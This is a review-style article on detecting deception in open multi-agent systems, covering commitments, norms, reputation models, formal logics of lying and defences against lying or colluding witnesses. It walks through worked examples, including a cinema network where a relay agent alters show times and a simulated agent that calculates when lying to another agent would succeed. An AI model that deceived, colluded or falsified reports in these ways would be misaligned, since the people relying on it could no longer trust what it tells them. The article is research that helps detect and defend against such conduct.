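# Detecting deception among autonomous agents with commitments, norms and reputation

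## Open agent systems, norms, commitments and reputation

A multi-agent system is a set of computer programs, called agents, that act for different people or organisations and do their work by sending each other messages. Detecting deception in such a system means finding out which agents pass on false information or break their promises, usually without seeing their internal workings. In one line of research, which dates from the 1990s, the agents keep a record of what each of them has publicly stated and promised. Rules forbid certain combinations of entries in this record, and an agent that cannot account for a forbidden combination loses standing with the others. Most of the vocabulary (norm, debtor, creditor, reputation) comes from human institutions, but each word has a narrower technical sense.

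### Open systems

Deception is hardest to detect in an open multi-agent system, where agents with different designers and owners can join or leave and cannot inspect each other's inner workings. Electronic marketplaces and file-sharing networks are typical examples. Artikis and Pitt, in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, list three marks of openness: the internal design of the members is not public, members need not agree on what is good for the system as a whole, and nobody can predict their behaviour. Their definition does not depend on whether agents can come and go. Other researchers, including Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004) in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, give this more weight because an agent that can leave can also escape the consequences of what it did.

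*Decentralized Monitoring of Agent Communications with a Reputation Model* (Muller and Vercouter, 2005) gives a small example that is useful for nearly everything that follows. Six agents form a peer-to-peer network, which has no central server and lets any machine send or answer queries. Agents 1, 3 and 4 run on mobile phones, and Agents 2, 5 and 6 run on desktop computers. Agents 3, 5 and 6 hold show times for two cinemas, the Méliès and the Royal. An agent that receives a query tries to answer it from its own data and also forwards it to its neighbours. The answers travel back along the path the query took.

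A user wants to see *Shrek* today and asks Agent 1 where it is playing. Agent 3 answers Agent 1 directly. Agents 5 and 6 send their answers to Agent 4, which merges them and forwards the result to Agent 1. Agent 6 reports that the film plays at the Méliès at 7 pm, but Agent 4 tells Agent 1 that it plays at the Royal at 8.30 pm and not at the Méliès.

The change favours one cinema at the expense of the other, and Muller and Vercouter think this was probably intentional. They add that a bug in Agent 4 could have the same effect. Agent 1 cannot inspect Agent 4's program and data to find out which it was, because they are on someone else's phone and the owner is not obliged to disclose them.

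Even access to an agent's program might not reveal its beliefs and intentions. Singh (1999) pointed out in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that there is no uniform way to determine the beliefs and intentions of autonomous agents that are built differently. One program may store its beliefs as explicit logical statements, while another may be a lookup table in which nothing clearly corresponds to a belief.

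Ordinary computer security is of limited help in detecting deception. A digital signature can show that a message came from a particular agent and was not altered afterwards, but not that the message is true. Detection therefore has to rely on behaviour that outsiders can see. Grizard, Vercouter and colleagues (2007), in *A Peer-to-Peer Normative System to Achieve Social Order*, treat every agent as a black box and check only the messages it sends and receives.

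### Norms

Checking messages requires a standard, which norms can provide. A norm is a stated rule about what agents must, may or must not do, and agents are able to break it. In deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with such rules, the obligation O(p) means "p ought to hold". A prohibition is an obligation of the form O(not p), which means that p ought not to hold, and p is then a prohibited state. If no such prohibition applies, p is permitted.

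O(p), which means that p ought to be the case, does not imply p. For example, the norm that relays ought to pass on answers unchanged does not imply that Agent 4 does so, and the norm still applies if it does not. A mismatch between what ought to be the case and what is the case is a violation, whether it is deliberate, mistaken or the result of a fault.

Designers who want agents to respect a norm can regiment it, which makes violations impossible, or regulate it, which leaves violations possible but gives agents reasons not to commit them. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, in *Regulated MAS* (multi-agent systems), credit this distinction to Jones and Sergot. For example, a bank's software can refuse any payment that would overdraw an account, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Roughly, designers can regiment what happens inside their own software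 but can only regulate what happens outside it.

In the cinema network, too, the software could easily discard any message in the wrong format, but it cannot discard false show times because it has no independent access to what the cinemas are showing. Better engineering would prevent some of this deception, but some would always be left to regulation. If Agent 6 signed its answer and the other agents accepted only signed originals, Agent 4 could no longer alter that answer unnoticed. However, Agent 4 could still fail to pass it on, and Agent 6 could sign a false show time.

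Regulation needs a sanction, a penalty that follows a violation. Grizard and colleagues reject fines for decentralised systems because there may be no way to make an agent pay when agents run on machines that belong to different people. They use loss of reputation instead, which does not need the offender's cooperation because the other agents hold the ratings and can refuse to deal with the offender. However, an agent with no further business in the system has little to lose. Noriega and colleagues likewise consider regulated systems in general worth building for repeated activities that the participants can perceive, not for one-off encounters.

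### Commitments

Norms about communication have to apply to something observable, which in this literature is usually a commitment. In older artificial intelligence work, the word meant an agent's attachment to its own belief or plan. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, calls this psychological commitment and contrasts it with social commitment, which holds between two parties. A social commitment is a public record that one agent, the debtor, is answerable to another, the creditor, for making sure that a statement is true or an action is done.

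The creditor need not be the one who benefits. In Singh's example, a shipper (the debtor) commits to a merchant (the creditor) to deliver a parcel to a customer, who appears only in the description of what the shipper is to do. The commitment also doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, so a shipper that never meant to deliver still owes the delivery. This is the main attraction of the idea for an open system, because others can establish from the messages that the commitment exists.

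In *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, Singh (2008) distinguishes dialectical commitments, which concern what holds, from practical commitments, which concern what is to be done. The same message can create either kind. A stock quote may be a claim about the current price of a share or an offer to sell at that price, depending on the market's conventions. If it is only a claim, a trader who tries to buy at that price and fails cannot complain of a broken promise.

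When Agent 6 reports the show time to Agent 4, it takes on a dialectical commitment. Agent 6 is the debtor, Agent 4 is the creditor, and the content is that *Shrek* plays at the Méliès at 7 pm. Agent 6 has to answer for the claim but does not have to do anything further.

Practical commitments are often conditional, as in "if you pay, I will deliver the goods". The seller owes no delivery until the buyer pays. Payment makes the commitment unconditional, and the seller violates it if the goods are then not delivered. Unlike a false claim, which can contradict another claim as soon as an agent makes it, a promise to act usually can't be broken until the action is due.

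Both kinds of commitment can change after an agent has made them. A creditor may release the debtor, and a debtor may cancel the commitment or delegate it to another agent. Whether cancelling is acceptable depends on the kind of commitment. If Agent 6 learns at noon that the Méliès has changed its programme, it should withdraw the old show time before it announces the new one, and doing so violates no consistency norm. It is not acceptable, however, for a seller to take the money and then cancel the delivery. Singh counts a seller as compliant only if it delivers what it owes once the condition is met, so when judging compliance he treats cancelling as no better than violating the commitment.

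### Three kinds of wrongdoing

With statements and promises on record, an agent can go wrong in at least three ways that call for different evidence.

An agent can make a false statement, as Agent 4 does about the Méliès. Such a statement can be exposed by checking the world, as when the user walks to the cinema, or by finding a second message that contradicts it. The second method is much easier for a program, but it shows only that at least one of the two messages is false, and finding out which may take more work.

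An agent can break a promise without sending conflicting messages. Suppose Agent 5 promises to tell Agent 1 by 6 pm if the Royal's show time changes. The time changes at 5 pm, and Agent 5 sends nothing. To catch Agent 5, an observer needs the original promise, a clock, and a way to know both that the show time changed and that no notice arrived.

The third kind is a false report by a witness, an agent that reports its observations or ratings of another agent. Agent 3 might tell Agent 1 that Agent 5 is unreliable when Agent 5 has always given correct answers, or might praise an accomplice. In *Robustness of reputation based trust*, Sen and Sajja (2002) studied an agent that picks a service provider by asking other agents, some of which lie.

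A false report about a provider has the same form as any other false statement, but it deserves separate treatment because it damages the ratings that agents use to protect themselves from the other two kinds of wrongdoing. It is also harder to refute, because a witness that complains of bad service may be describing a transaction nobody else saw, and another agent's good experience with the same provider does not contradict the complaint.

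None of the three requires an intention to mislead. Deception, in the sense of causing another agent to hold a false belief, overlaps with each of them but is not the same as any. A false statement that nobody believes deceives no one, and researchers disagree about whether an honest mistake that misleads someone counts as deception.

### Trust and reputation

Jøsang (2009) distinguishes trust from reputation, which are conflated in everyday speech. He notes that we can speak of trusting somebody because of a good reputation, but can also say "I trust you despite your bad reputation". Both make sense, so trust and reputation must be different. In his account, reputation is public, common opinion, while trust is subjective and draws on both private and public information, with more weight on the private. If Agent 4 has given Agent 2 correct answers for a year, Agent 2 may reasonably keep using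 it even when other agents complain about it.

Ramchurn and colleagues define trust as a belief that the other party will do what it says, or will return a favour, when it could gain more by defecting. This condition matters because an agent that has kept its word only when it had nothing to gain by cheating has given rather weak evidence of how it will behave when it has something to gain.

In work of this type, reputation means an estimate of how an agent will behave, based on its past conduct or on what others report about it. Each agent may keep its own estimate. A marketplace can collect opinions and display one score per seller, but a peer-to-peer network has no central place to do this, so Grizard and colleagues let two agents hold different values for the same target. The estimate can take any number of values, while the trust decision that follows is a yes-or-no choice about whether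 to accept a message or deal with an agent.

### From a message to a decision

Muller and Vercouter connect commitments, norms and reputation in four steps: record, detect, rate and decide. They later built a fuller model from the same three elements in *L.I.A.R* (2008). The cinema network illustrates the four steps.

Agent 6 is answerable to Agent 4 for the claim that *Shrek* plays at the Méliès at 7 pm, and Agent 4 is answerable to Agent 1 for the claim that it does not play there at all. No central ledger records these commitments. Each agent knows only the messages it has sent, received or overheard, so Agent 1 knows about the second commitment but not the first, and that message alone gives it no reason to suspect anything. The scheme also assumes that senders cannot deny sending a message that another agent observed.

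Detection therefore depends on an agent that can see both entries. In one version of the example, Agent 2 overhears both exchanges and notices that Agent 4 accepted one claim and then passed on another that contradicts it, which the formal definition of 2005 prohibits. Agent 2 sends Agent 4 copies of the two messages to give it a chance to explain. Agent 4 may have had reason to disbelieve Agent 6 and have explicitly refused its claim before answering Agent 1, in which case Agent 2 simply missed a message. Unless Agent 4 can produce that refusal, Agent 2 treats the contradiction as a confirmed lie. This does not establish a motive, because a relay with a bug would fail the challenge in the same way as a relay paid by the Royal.

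Agent 2 now lowers its rating of Agent 4 and can warn Agent 1 in two ways. The more useful way is to forward the original messages, so that Agent 1 can find the contradiction for itself. If Agent 2 reports only that it has lowered Agent 4's reputation, Agent 1 has to rely on Agent 2's judgement and honesty, and the report about Agent 4 might itself be false.

When Agent 4 next relays an answer, Agent 1 must decide whether to accept it, and may see no message that contradicts it. Some lies are never contradicted, either because the liar is consistent or because no single agent sees enough of the messages. The rating is useful in these cases because Agent 1 can reject the answer based on Agent 4's past behavior, though it will sometimes reject a true answer. This protection lasts only as long as Agent 4 keeps the same identity. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a seller that delivers poor goods,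 leaves the system as soon as it has been paid, and rejoins under a new identity. If Agent 4's owner does the same, Agent 1 will have no record of the new agent's past behavior.

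## The 1990s: from private beliefs to public commitments

The older approach defined messages by what the sender believed and intended. Nobody could enforce such definitions in an open system, so researchers began to judge agents by their public commitments instead. The belief-based approach is closer to the ordinary idea of honesty, though, and some researchers still hold that an agent lies only if it disbelieves what it says and means to mislead.

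### Messages defined by beliefs

An agent communication language is a standard set of message types, such as informing, requesting and promising, with rules that define what each type means. One of the best known is FIPA ACL, published by a standards body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. Under its rules, an agent that sends an *inform* message must believe the statement in it and intend the receiver to believe it too. The message is sincere if both conditions hold.

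Suppose the agents in the cinema network used FIPA ACL. When Agent 4 tells Agent 1 that *Shrek* is not playing at the Méliès, it complies with the standard only if it believes this. Agent 1 has no way to find out whether it does, because asking would only produce another message whose sincerity Agent 1 cannot check. McBurney and Parsons point out in *Engineering Democracy in Open Agent Systems* that a clever enough agent can always simulate whatever mental state a language requires, and conclude that no agent can ever finally verify another's compliance with such a language.

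FIPA ACL has no message for retracting a statement, so an agent that has said the sky is blue and now believes it is red can only send a second *inform* that contradicts the first. McBurney and Parsons note that even with both messages, the receiver cannot tell whether the sender has changed its mind, is malicious or has faulty code.

Defining messages by agents' private beliefs causes few problems when one team writes all the agents and can read those beliefs. Singh had open systems in mind and proposed defining messages by social commitments instead.

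### Singh's account of commitments

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). The letters x and y stand for the debtor and the creditor, and G stands for what Singh calls the context group. The discharge condition, p, must become true for the debtor to fulfil the commitment. The debtor and creditor deal with each other within the context group. Its norms apply to the commitment, and they can appeal to the group if they disagree. In Agent 6's commitment to Agent 4 about the Méliès, G is the cinema network and p is the statement that *Shrek* plays there at 7 pm.

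Singh lists six operations on commitments:

| Operation | Effect | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The commitment comes into force | The debtor, typically by sending a message or taking on a role |
| Discharge | The condition p becomes true, which fulfils the commitment | The debtor, by acting |
| Cancel | The debtor revokes the commitment | The debtor, within the group's rules |
| Release | The commitment ends and counts as neither kept nor broken | The creditor or the group |
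| Delegate | Another agent becomes the debtor | The new debtor or the group |
| Assign | Another agent becomes the creditor | The present creditor, if it has the authority, or the group |

An agent can perform most of these operations just by sending the right message. To discharge a commitment, however, it must do what it committed to do, so a shipper has to deliver the parcel and not just announce the delivery. A message is enough only when the commitment was to send one, such as Agent 5's promise to report a change in the Royal's show time.

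Rules about these operations tie commitments to norms. A group can have a policy that an agent may cancel one commitment only if it also cancels another. In the cinema network, such a policy could stop Agent 4 from withdrawing its claim about the Méliès while it keeps sending people to the Royal. In Singh's terms, an agent ought to do something if it has a commitment to the whole group to do it and cannot cancel that commitment. A taboo is a similar, unspoken commitment by every member that something will not happen, and the group may expel a member that breaks it.

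Singh's most important claim for detection is that commitments and their conditions "are evaluated in the world, not in the mind of any agent". He contrasts a commitment to make the sky green with a commitment to make the sky appear green to the creditor. The creditor's mind matters to the second commitment only because the condition mentions it. An agent could likewise commit to being sincere, but outsiders still could not judge whether it had kept that commitment.

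Singh also argues that a commitment does not depend on what the two parties know about each other. Castelfranchi, an earlier theorist of social commitment, had required that the creditor want the result and that both parties know this. Singh gives the counterexample of a professor who posts a letter offering a student a research assistantship. In his view, the professor is committed once the letter is in the post, before the student knows about it. If the letter gets lost, the professor can escape the commitment, but only because the student and the university never learn of it. Anyone who could produce the letter could prove the commitment existed.

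Because the account covers statements as well as promises, Agent 4's claim that the film is not at the Méliès fails if the film is there, whatever Agent 4 believed. However, other agents that have only the messages can check only whether Agent 4's statements are consistent with one another. McBurney and Parsons say Singh's approach makes this consistency check possible.

Singh's ontology leaves out time and has no formal semantics. His companion paper on agent languages uses temporal logic, which can express what holds at different times. Verdicchio and Colombetti likewise proposed a logical framework in which agents create and manipulate commitments by communicating, if certain contextual conditions hold.

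### Fraud and lying in formal logic

Other researchers kept beliefs in their definitions and tried to make those definitions exact. Firozabadi, Tan and Lee wanted to verify that trade procedures leave no room for fraud. Their 1998 paper, *Formal definitions of fraud*, defines fraud as a violation combined with a deception. A seller that fails to ship the goods commits a violation, and it commits fraud if it also gets the buyer to believe that the goods are on their way. A poker player who bluffs creates a false belief but breaks no rule, so bluffing is not fraud.

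Heidenreich's *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) sets out the four versions of deception that Firozabadi, Tan and Lee considered. In the table below, s is the deceiver and r is the target. B(s, p) means that s believes p, E(s, p) means that s brings p about, and H(s, p) means that s attempts to bring p about, successfully or not.

| | s succeeds | s attempts it |
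|---|---|---|
| s does not believe p | not B(s, p) and E(s, B(r, p)) | not B(s, p) and H(s, B(r, p)) |
| s believes p is false | B(s, not p) and E(s, B(r, p)) | B(s, not p) and H(s, B(r, p)) |

The top row is broader because it also covers a seller that assures the buyer the goods have left without knowing whether they have. Heidenreich rejects both versions with H, arguing that a failed attempt to deceive is not a deception. Heidenreich also faults all four versions for leaving out the intention to deceive and any evidence that the deceiver gives the target. In 2001, Jones and Firozabadi revised their definition to include such evidence. The deceiver now uses a message that counts as grounds for p under the rules of some institution, as shipping documents do in trade.

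An outsider can use the contract and the delivery date, which are public, to show that the seller broke its commitment. To show deception under any of these formulas, it would also have to show that the seller did not believe its own assurance, which it cannot establish from public facts.

Definitions of lying make the same demand. Heidenreich takes five requirements from the philosophical literature. The speaker must make a statement, address it to someone, believe that it is false and intend to deceive the addressee. The fifth requirement is that the definition must not depend on success: an estate agent who lies about the quality of a parquet floor has lied even if the customer is a carpenter and sees through it. Of the definitions in modal logic (logic with added operators for notions such as belief and intention), Heidenreich finds only one that meets all five, by Sakama, Caminada and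 Herzig (2010):

Tell(s, r, p) and B(s, not p) and I(s, B(r, p))

That is, s tells r that p, believes that p is false, and intends r to believe p. The formula does not require p to be false, so a speaker who tries to deceive but accidentally tells the truth has still lied.

Heidenreich lists lie detection as an open problem. Muller and Vercouter had already published a detection procedure, but it was possible only because they defined a lie as a contradiction between commitments, without reference to belief.

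### Does a lie require intent?

A good test of the two approaches is an agent that unknowingly passes on a falsehood. Suppose Agent 6 tells Agent 4 that *Shrek* plays at the Méliès at 7 pm, but the cinema has cancelled the showing. Agent 4 believes Agent 6 and tells Agent 1, whose user walks to the Méliès for nothing.

Heidenreich discusses an estate agent in the same position, who tells a customer that a flat has recently been renovated because he honestly believes it. Most philosophers, according to the review, would not call this a lie, and adding the requirement that the speaker believe the statement false is meant to exclude such cases. On Singh's account, however, Agent 4 has a commitment to Agent 1 that has failed. The two approaches disagree in the opposite direction when a would-be liar happens to be right:

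| What Agent 4 tells Agent 1 | A lie for Sakama and colleagues? | Commitment fulfilled? |
|---|---|---|
| A falsehood that it believes | No | No |
| A falsehood that it disbelieves, in order to mislead | Yes | No |
| A truth that it disbelieves, in order to mislead | Yes | Yes |

A program that checks only for contradictions may not detect any of these. In the test case, Agent 4 accepted a claim and repeated it, which is consistent. But if Agent 4 learns of the cancellation at 5 pm and tells Agent 2 that there is no showing, but forgets to withdraw what it told Agent 1, anyone who sees both messages will find a contradiction. An honest agent can therefore come under suspicion for correcting itself, while one that sticks to its falsehood stays consistent.

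Those who think intent is essential to deception can fairly object that such a contradiction proves only inconsistency, and that a record of commitments misses much real deception. Heidenreich's estate agent can say truthfully that the parquet shines, hoping the customer will infer that it is high quality, or can keep quiet about the noisy neighbours who drove out the last tenant. He makes no false statement in either case, so there is no failed commitment to find.

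In an open system, only agents' public commitments can be checked. A definition of lying by Sklar, Parsons and Davies, which Heidenreich also reviews, shows why. In their model, an agent can lie if its own knowledge supports "not p" but it can argue for p using invented premises. The lie has the same public effect as an honest assertion, adding p to the speaker's commitment store, the set of claims it has publicly made. Sklar, Parsons and Davies considered a separate message type for lies but saw that it would be useless, since an agent that announces it is lying cannot deceive anyone. The honest agent and the liar therefore differ only in the private part of the model. However, the liar has to remember its invented premises for each partner, and may contradict itself if it forgets them.

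The public standard seems better suited to deciding whom to rely on. Agent 1's user wasted the evening whether Agent 4 was lying or mistaken, and if Agent 4 often passes on false show times, Agent 1 has reason to look elsewhere. Agent 4's low rating should then count as a judgement of its reliability, not its character. Agent 4 can also protect itself without anyone needing to know what it believes. If it had told Agent 1 only that Agent 6 reported a 7 pm showing, its claim would have been true. Naming Agent 6 afterwards would not shift the commitment, because under Singh's rules a debtor cannot transfer a commitment on its own.

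Intent still matters for predicting what an agent will do next, so researchers have a reason to model it even if they cannot observe it. An honest relay will probably correct its data once someone points out the mistake, while a relay in the pay of the Royal may only become more careful about who can overhear it.

### Modelling the deceiver's mind

Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) built such a model in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*. Theory of mind is the ability to form a picture of what others believe and want. They define deception as an agent's intention to make another agent believe something the deceiver believes is false, in pursuit of a further goal. The deceiver must also have a model of its target's mind, because otherwise the target's false belief may arise by chance. By this definition, Agent 4 deceives nobody in the test case, because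 it believes the show time. If Agent 4 believed the show time but hoped Agent 1 would draw a further conclusion from it that Agent 4 believed was false, it would be deceiving with a sincere statement.

In their worked example, an agent called Donald wants another agent, Ivan, to believe q. Donald believes that p and q are both false, but knows that Ivan will infer q from p. When Ivan asks whether p is true, Donald simulates Ivan's reaction to each possible answer and finds that only saying that p is true would lead Ivan to believe q. It then estimates its chance of success by multiplying Ivan's trust in it (0.4), its own communicative skill (0.8) and its confidence in its model of Ivan (0.8), which gives about 0.26. Donald is cautious and attempts deception only when this estimate is at least 0.75, so it answers truthfully that p is false.

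But Ivan is sceptical. It accepts an answer only if its trust is at least 0.75, and otherwise believes the opposite. Its trust is 0.4, so it concludes that p is true and infers q, as Donald wanted. Sarkadi and colleagues call this unintended deception, which is slightly awkward because their own definition of deception requires an intention. A reckless Donald, with a threshold of 0.25, would have lied and failed, because Ivan would have reversed that answer too.

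The paper presents the result as a warning that scepticism can help deceivers. That seems right for agents built like Ivan, but it depends on their rule of believing the opposite of what a distrusted agent says. If Ivan had stayed undecided about p, Donald's truthful answer would not have misled it.

A more basic limit is that the simulation doesn't show whether a particular stranger is attempting deception, though it can help a designer see when deception would benefit an agent. The modellers specify what Donald believes and wants, and they leave open how to calculate trust, skill and confidence. Agent 1 has none of this information about Agent 4.

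*Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (Sarkadi, 2024) later proposed a framework called DAMAS for inferring intent from evidence. It would combine models of this kind with methods from intelligence analysis. Analysts would compare several explanations of why an agent acted as it did, check how well the evidence supports each one, and choose the best. One aim is to separate intentional from unintentional deception. Another is to identify "banal" deception, in which the technology does not deceive on its own but its designers made it deceptive in a certain context.

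In the cinema case, an analyst could consider whether Agent 4 trusted Agent 6 or knew about the cancellation. If a message from the Méliès reached Agent 4 before it answered Agent 1, the second explanation would be more likely, though Agent 4 might have failed to process the message. DAMAS was a proposal, not a working system, so no results show how often such inferences would be correct. Much of the evidence would have to come from the same public messages that the commitment approach uses.

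Gaudou, Herzig and Longin (2009), in *Logical formalization of social commitments*, tried to bring the two approaches together. They accepted that commitments make it possible to verify what messages mean, but objected that the notion was not clearly defined or connected to the agents' own reasoning. Their solution combines a logic of belief, desire and intention with a logic of what is "grounded", meaning publicly established between agents. Such a logic can express both that Agent 4 has publicly put forward the 7 pm showing and that it privately believes in it. If Agent 4 were lying, only the private part would differ. This makes the distinction between honesty and lying precise, but Agent 1 still sees only the public part.

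McBurney and Parsons offer a more practical compromise, which they call contestability. Other agents may challenge a statement and demand reasons for it, so a liar has to invent arguments that support one another and withstand criticism. If Agent 1 challenges Agent 4 in the test case, Agent 4 can produce the message from Agent 6. The message is good evidence that Agent 4 did not make up the show time, though Agents 4 and 6 could still be working together.

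They also describe a way to grade claims by the arguments for and against them. Agent 4's claim would start as "probable", because it has a consistent argument in its favour and none against it. If Agent 3 then argued that the showing was off, the claim would drop to "plausible". If Agent 4 rebutted that argument, the claim would rise to "confirmed", even though the Méliès had cancelled the film. The grades measure how well a claim has been defended in debate, so a false claim can earn a high grade if its defender is skilful.

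McBurney and Parsons claim only that contestability makes insincerity harder to keep up, not that it exposes what an agent really believes. Some language model researchers have also settled for definitions based on behaviour, although the developers of those models can at least inspect the program.

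## 1999 to 2003: reputation systems and the witnesses who lie to them

While Singh and others were working out what a message commits its sender to, related research, some of it also by Singh, set aside the meaning of messages and computed reputation from ratings of past dealings. The ratings that agents got from one another proved to be the weak point, and false ratings became the first kind of deception researchers studied in detail.

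### From ratings to reputation

*Robustness of reputation based trust* contains one of the simplest ways to compute such an estimate. An agent scores each dealing between 0 and 1 and then updates its estimate of the provider:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest score

The learning rate α sets how quickly new evidence displaces old. Suppose Agent 1 in the cinema network starts with a neutral estimate of 0.5 for Agent 5, uses α = 0.3, and scores Agent 5's first answer at 0.9. Its estimate rises to 0.62. Sen and Sajja use a smaller α for interactions an agent has only watched, because an observer sees the result less accurately than a participant does.

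An agent that has never dealt with a provider has no scores for it, so it must ask witnesses. *Believing others* (Sen, 2002) describes an early experiment by Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci in which agents searched for food. Cheaters, who snatched food that others had found, did better than respectful agents, who did not. The respectful agents almost caught up when they began telling each other who the cheaters were, but they believed whatever they heard. Yu and Singh, in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, acknowledge that their earlier system also assumed that every witness was honest.

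When a reputation depends on witnesses, anyone can change it by sending a false report. Sen points out that even a helpful agent has a motive to lie, since a negative report about a good partner keeps other agents away and leaves the partner with more time for the liar.

False ratings are also convenient to study because a rating is a number. A witness lies by giving a different number, and the agent that receives it can compare it with its own later experience without having to interpret a sentence or work out what the witness believed.

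### How many witnesses to ask

Sen and Sajja assume that an agent knows how many liars there are but not who they are. Each witness rates a provider as high or low, and a liar always gives the opposite of what it believes. The agent asks several randomly chosen witnesses and picks a provider that most of them rate as high.

A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose each witness is honest with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and honest witnesses are always right. With three witnesses, the majority is right if all three are honest (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which gives 0.784 in total. The same calculation for other numbers gives:

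| Witnesses asked | Majority right, 30% liars | Majority right, 60% liars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The actual rule in *Robustness of reputation based trust* allows for the fact that an agent doesn't ask the same witness twice. With N agents, l liars and a target probability g, the agent asks the smallest number q for which

Σ C(N − l, i) × C(l, q − i) / C(N, q) ≥ g

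where the sum runs over every i greater than q/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The left side is the probability that honest witnesses outnumber liars in the sample. If 12 out of 40 agents lie, for example, an agent that wants 95% confidence has to ask 11 witnesses.

Sen and Sajja tested the rule with 40 agents. Good providers scored 0.8 on average and poor ones 0.2. With a 95% target, performance held steady up to about 16 liars and then declined. They attribute the decline to the required number of witnesses exceeding the population. This seems to conflict with their formula, because an agent that asks everyone is certain to get an honest majority if fewer than half are liars. A more likely cause is that the formula treats every honest witness as correct, while honest witnesses in the simulation had only noisy observations. Performance also fell when agents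 underestimated the number of liars or when fewer agents could watch each dealing.

Once more than half of the witnesses lie, asking more of them makes the result worse, as the last column of the table shows. Because the liars invert everything they report, the combined reports from a sample with a lying majority favor the poor providers over the good ones.

Collusion can do damage even when well under half of the witnesses are liars. Suppose Agent 1 finds its three witnesses by asking one neighbour for names, and that liars recommend only liars and honest agents only honest ones. All three witnesses then tell the truth with probability 0.7 and all three lie with probability 0.3, so asking three is no better than asking one. The formula is valid only if the liars cannot influence which witnesses the agent asks.

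### Liars who vouch for each other

Sen's *Believing others* tests collusion directly, in a setting where a report can be any number and not just a vote. In his simulation, 100 agents each have to deliver 500 packages from a central depot. An agent that is about to leave the depot can take another agent's package too, which usually costs it less than it saves the other agent. Selfish agents ask for help but never give it. Reciprocating agents decide at random, with a probability that depends on past exchanges:

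probability of helping = 1 / (1 + exp((C − β × C_avg − B) / τ))

C is the extra cost of helping, C_avg is the average cost of the helper's own tasks, and B is the balance of help, which is the help it has received from the other agent minus the help it has given. β sets how generous the helper is to strangers, and τ sets how sharply the probability changes with cost.

For example, a package might cost the helper 3 extra units, with an average task cost of 4 and τ = 0.75. A cautious agent (β = 0.5) then helps a stranger with probability 0.21, while a generous one (β = 2) almost always helps. If the generous agent has already given the other agent 8 units of help and received none, its probability of helping drops to about 0.02.

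Cautious reciprocators did better than selfish agents until selfish agents made up about 80% of the population. Generous reciprocators did worse than selfish agents in every mix, because each had to be exploited before it learned. Sen therefore had the generous agents add up the balances everyone reported. This worked well as long as the selfish agents reported honestly.

He then let them lie in two ways. Individual liars reported a negative balance for any agent that had helped them. This did no noticeable harm until about half the population was lying, after which the reciprocators stopped helping each other. Colluding liars slandered their helpers in the same way and also reported a balance of +10 for everyone else, including their fellow liars. They overwhelmed the reciprocators when they made up only 20% of the population. The reciprocators ended up doing about 75% more work than if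 they had delivered all their packages alone.

The formula shows why collusion was so effective. If the generous agent's own balance with a selfish agent is −8 but two colluders each report +10, the total is +12 and the generous agent almost certainly helps again. Sen chose the value of 10, and a larger one would presumably let fewer liars do the same damage, since believing agents add up the reports they receive.

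The solution was to count only the reports of agents that had given more help than they had received. With half the population colluding, reciprocators then finished in about 1,630 time units and the liars in about 1,945, compared with roughly 2,000 for an agent working alone. Collusion among the liars made no difference because the other agents ignored their reports.

This defence takes time to work. When each agent had fewer than about 100 packages to deliver, selfish agents did slightly better, because they could exploit one reciprocator after another before their reputation spread. They also did better in a population of 500, where each reciprocator lost a little to very many of them. The defence assumes that helpful agents are honest, so it does not account for the helpful liar that Sen describes. He suggests that agents would have to learn separately how helpful and how truthful each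 other agent is.

### Discounting witnesses who prove wrong

In Yu and Singh's 2003 method, an agent learns how truthful each witness is by comparing what the witness said about a provider with how the provider then behaved. The agent finds witnesses by asking its neighbours, and those who don't know the provider refer it to others. Witnesses may report only their own dealings, because if they also passed on what they had heard, the agent might count the same experience several times, and rumours could build up.

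Instead of a single score, a witness reports a belief function from the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence, which divides a total weight of 1 between "trustworthy", "not trustworthy" and "don't know". Weight that does not support "trustworthy" can therefore go to "don't know", whereas an ordinary probability would count it all as "not trustworthy". In the experiments, a witness considered up to ten past dealings with the provider. The share with a quality of 0.5 or more went to "trustworthy", the share at 0.1 or less to "not trustworthy", and the rest to "don't know". A witness with eight dealings at 0.9 and two at 0.3 would therefore report (0.8, 0, 0.2).

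Yu and Singh model three kinds of deceptive witness. If x is the true quality of a dealing and α, here a measure of exaggeration, lies between 0 and 1, the witness reports:

- complementary: 1 − x
- exaggerated positive: α + x − αx
- exaggerated negative: x − αx/(1 − α)

For a true quality of 0.9 and α = 0.1, these give 0.1, 0.91 and 0.8. A complementary liar with the same ten dealings as the honest witness would change their values to 0.1 for eight and 0.7 for two, and report (0.2, 0.8, 0).

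The agent combines two reports using Dempster's rule, which multiplies every part of one report by every part of the other. "Trustworthy" combined with "trustworthy" or "don't know" counts as "trustworthy", and the same goes for "not trustworthy". The agent discards the products in which the witnesses contradict each other and scales up the rest to add up to 1 again. For the honest witness and the liar, 0.64 of the weight is contradictory. The remaining 0.36 consists of 0.20 for "trustworthy" and 0.16 for "not trustworthy", which become 0.56 and 0.44 after scaling, so one liar has reduced a strong recommendation to a nearly even split.

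The defence is to give each witness a weight w, which starts at 1. The agent multiplies the witness's first two numbers by w and moves the remainder to "don't know", so that a discredited witness counts as an ignorant one. After dealing with the provider itself, the agent converts each report into a probability p that the provider is trustworthy:

p = (trustworthy + don't know) / (1 + don't know)

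Agent 1 then compares p with its own rating ρ and multiplies the witness's weight by 1 − |p − ρ|/2. This is a version of the weighted majority algorithm, a general method for learning which advisers to follow. If Agent 1 rates the provider at 0.9, the honest witness (p = 0.83) keeps 97% of its weight, while the liar (p = 0.2) keeps 65%. Once the liar's weight falls to 0.2, its report shrinks to (0.04, 0.16, 0.8), and combining it with the honest report gives 0.78 for "trustworthy", close to the value from the honest report alone.

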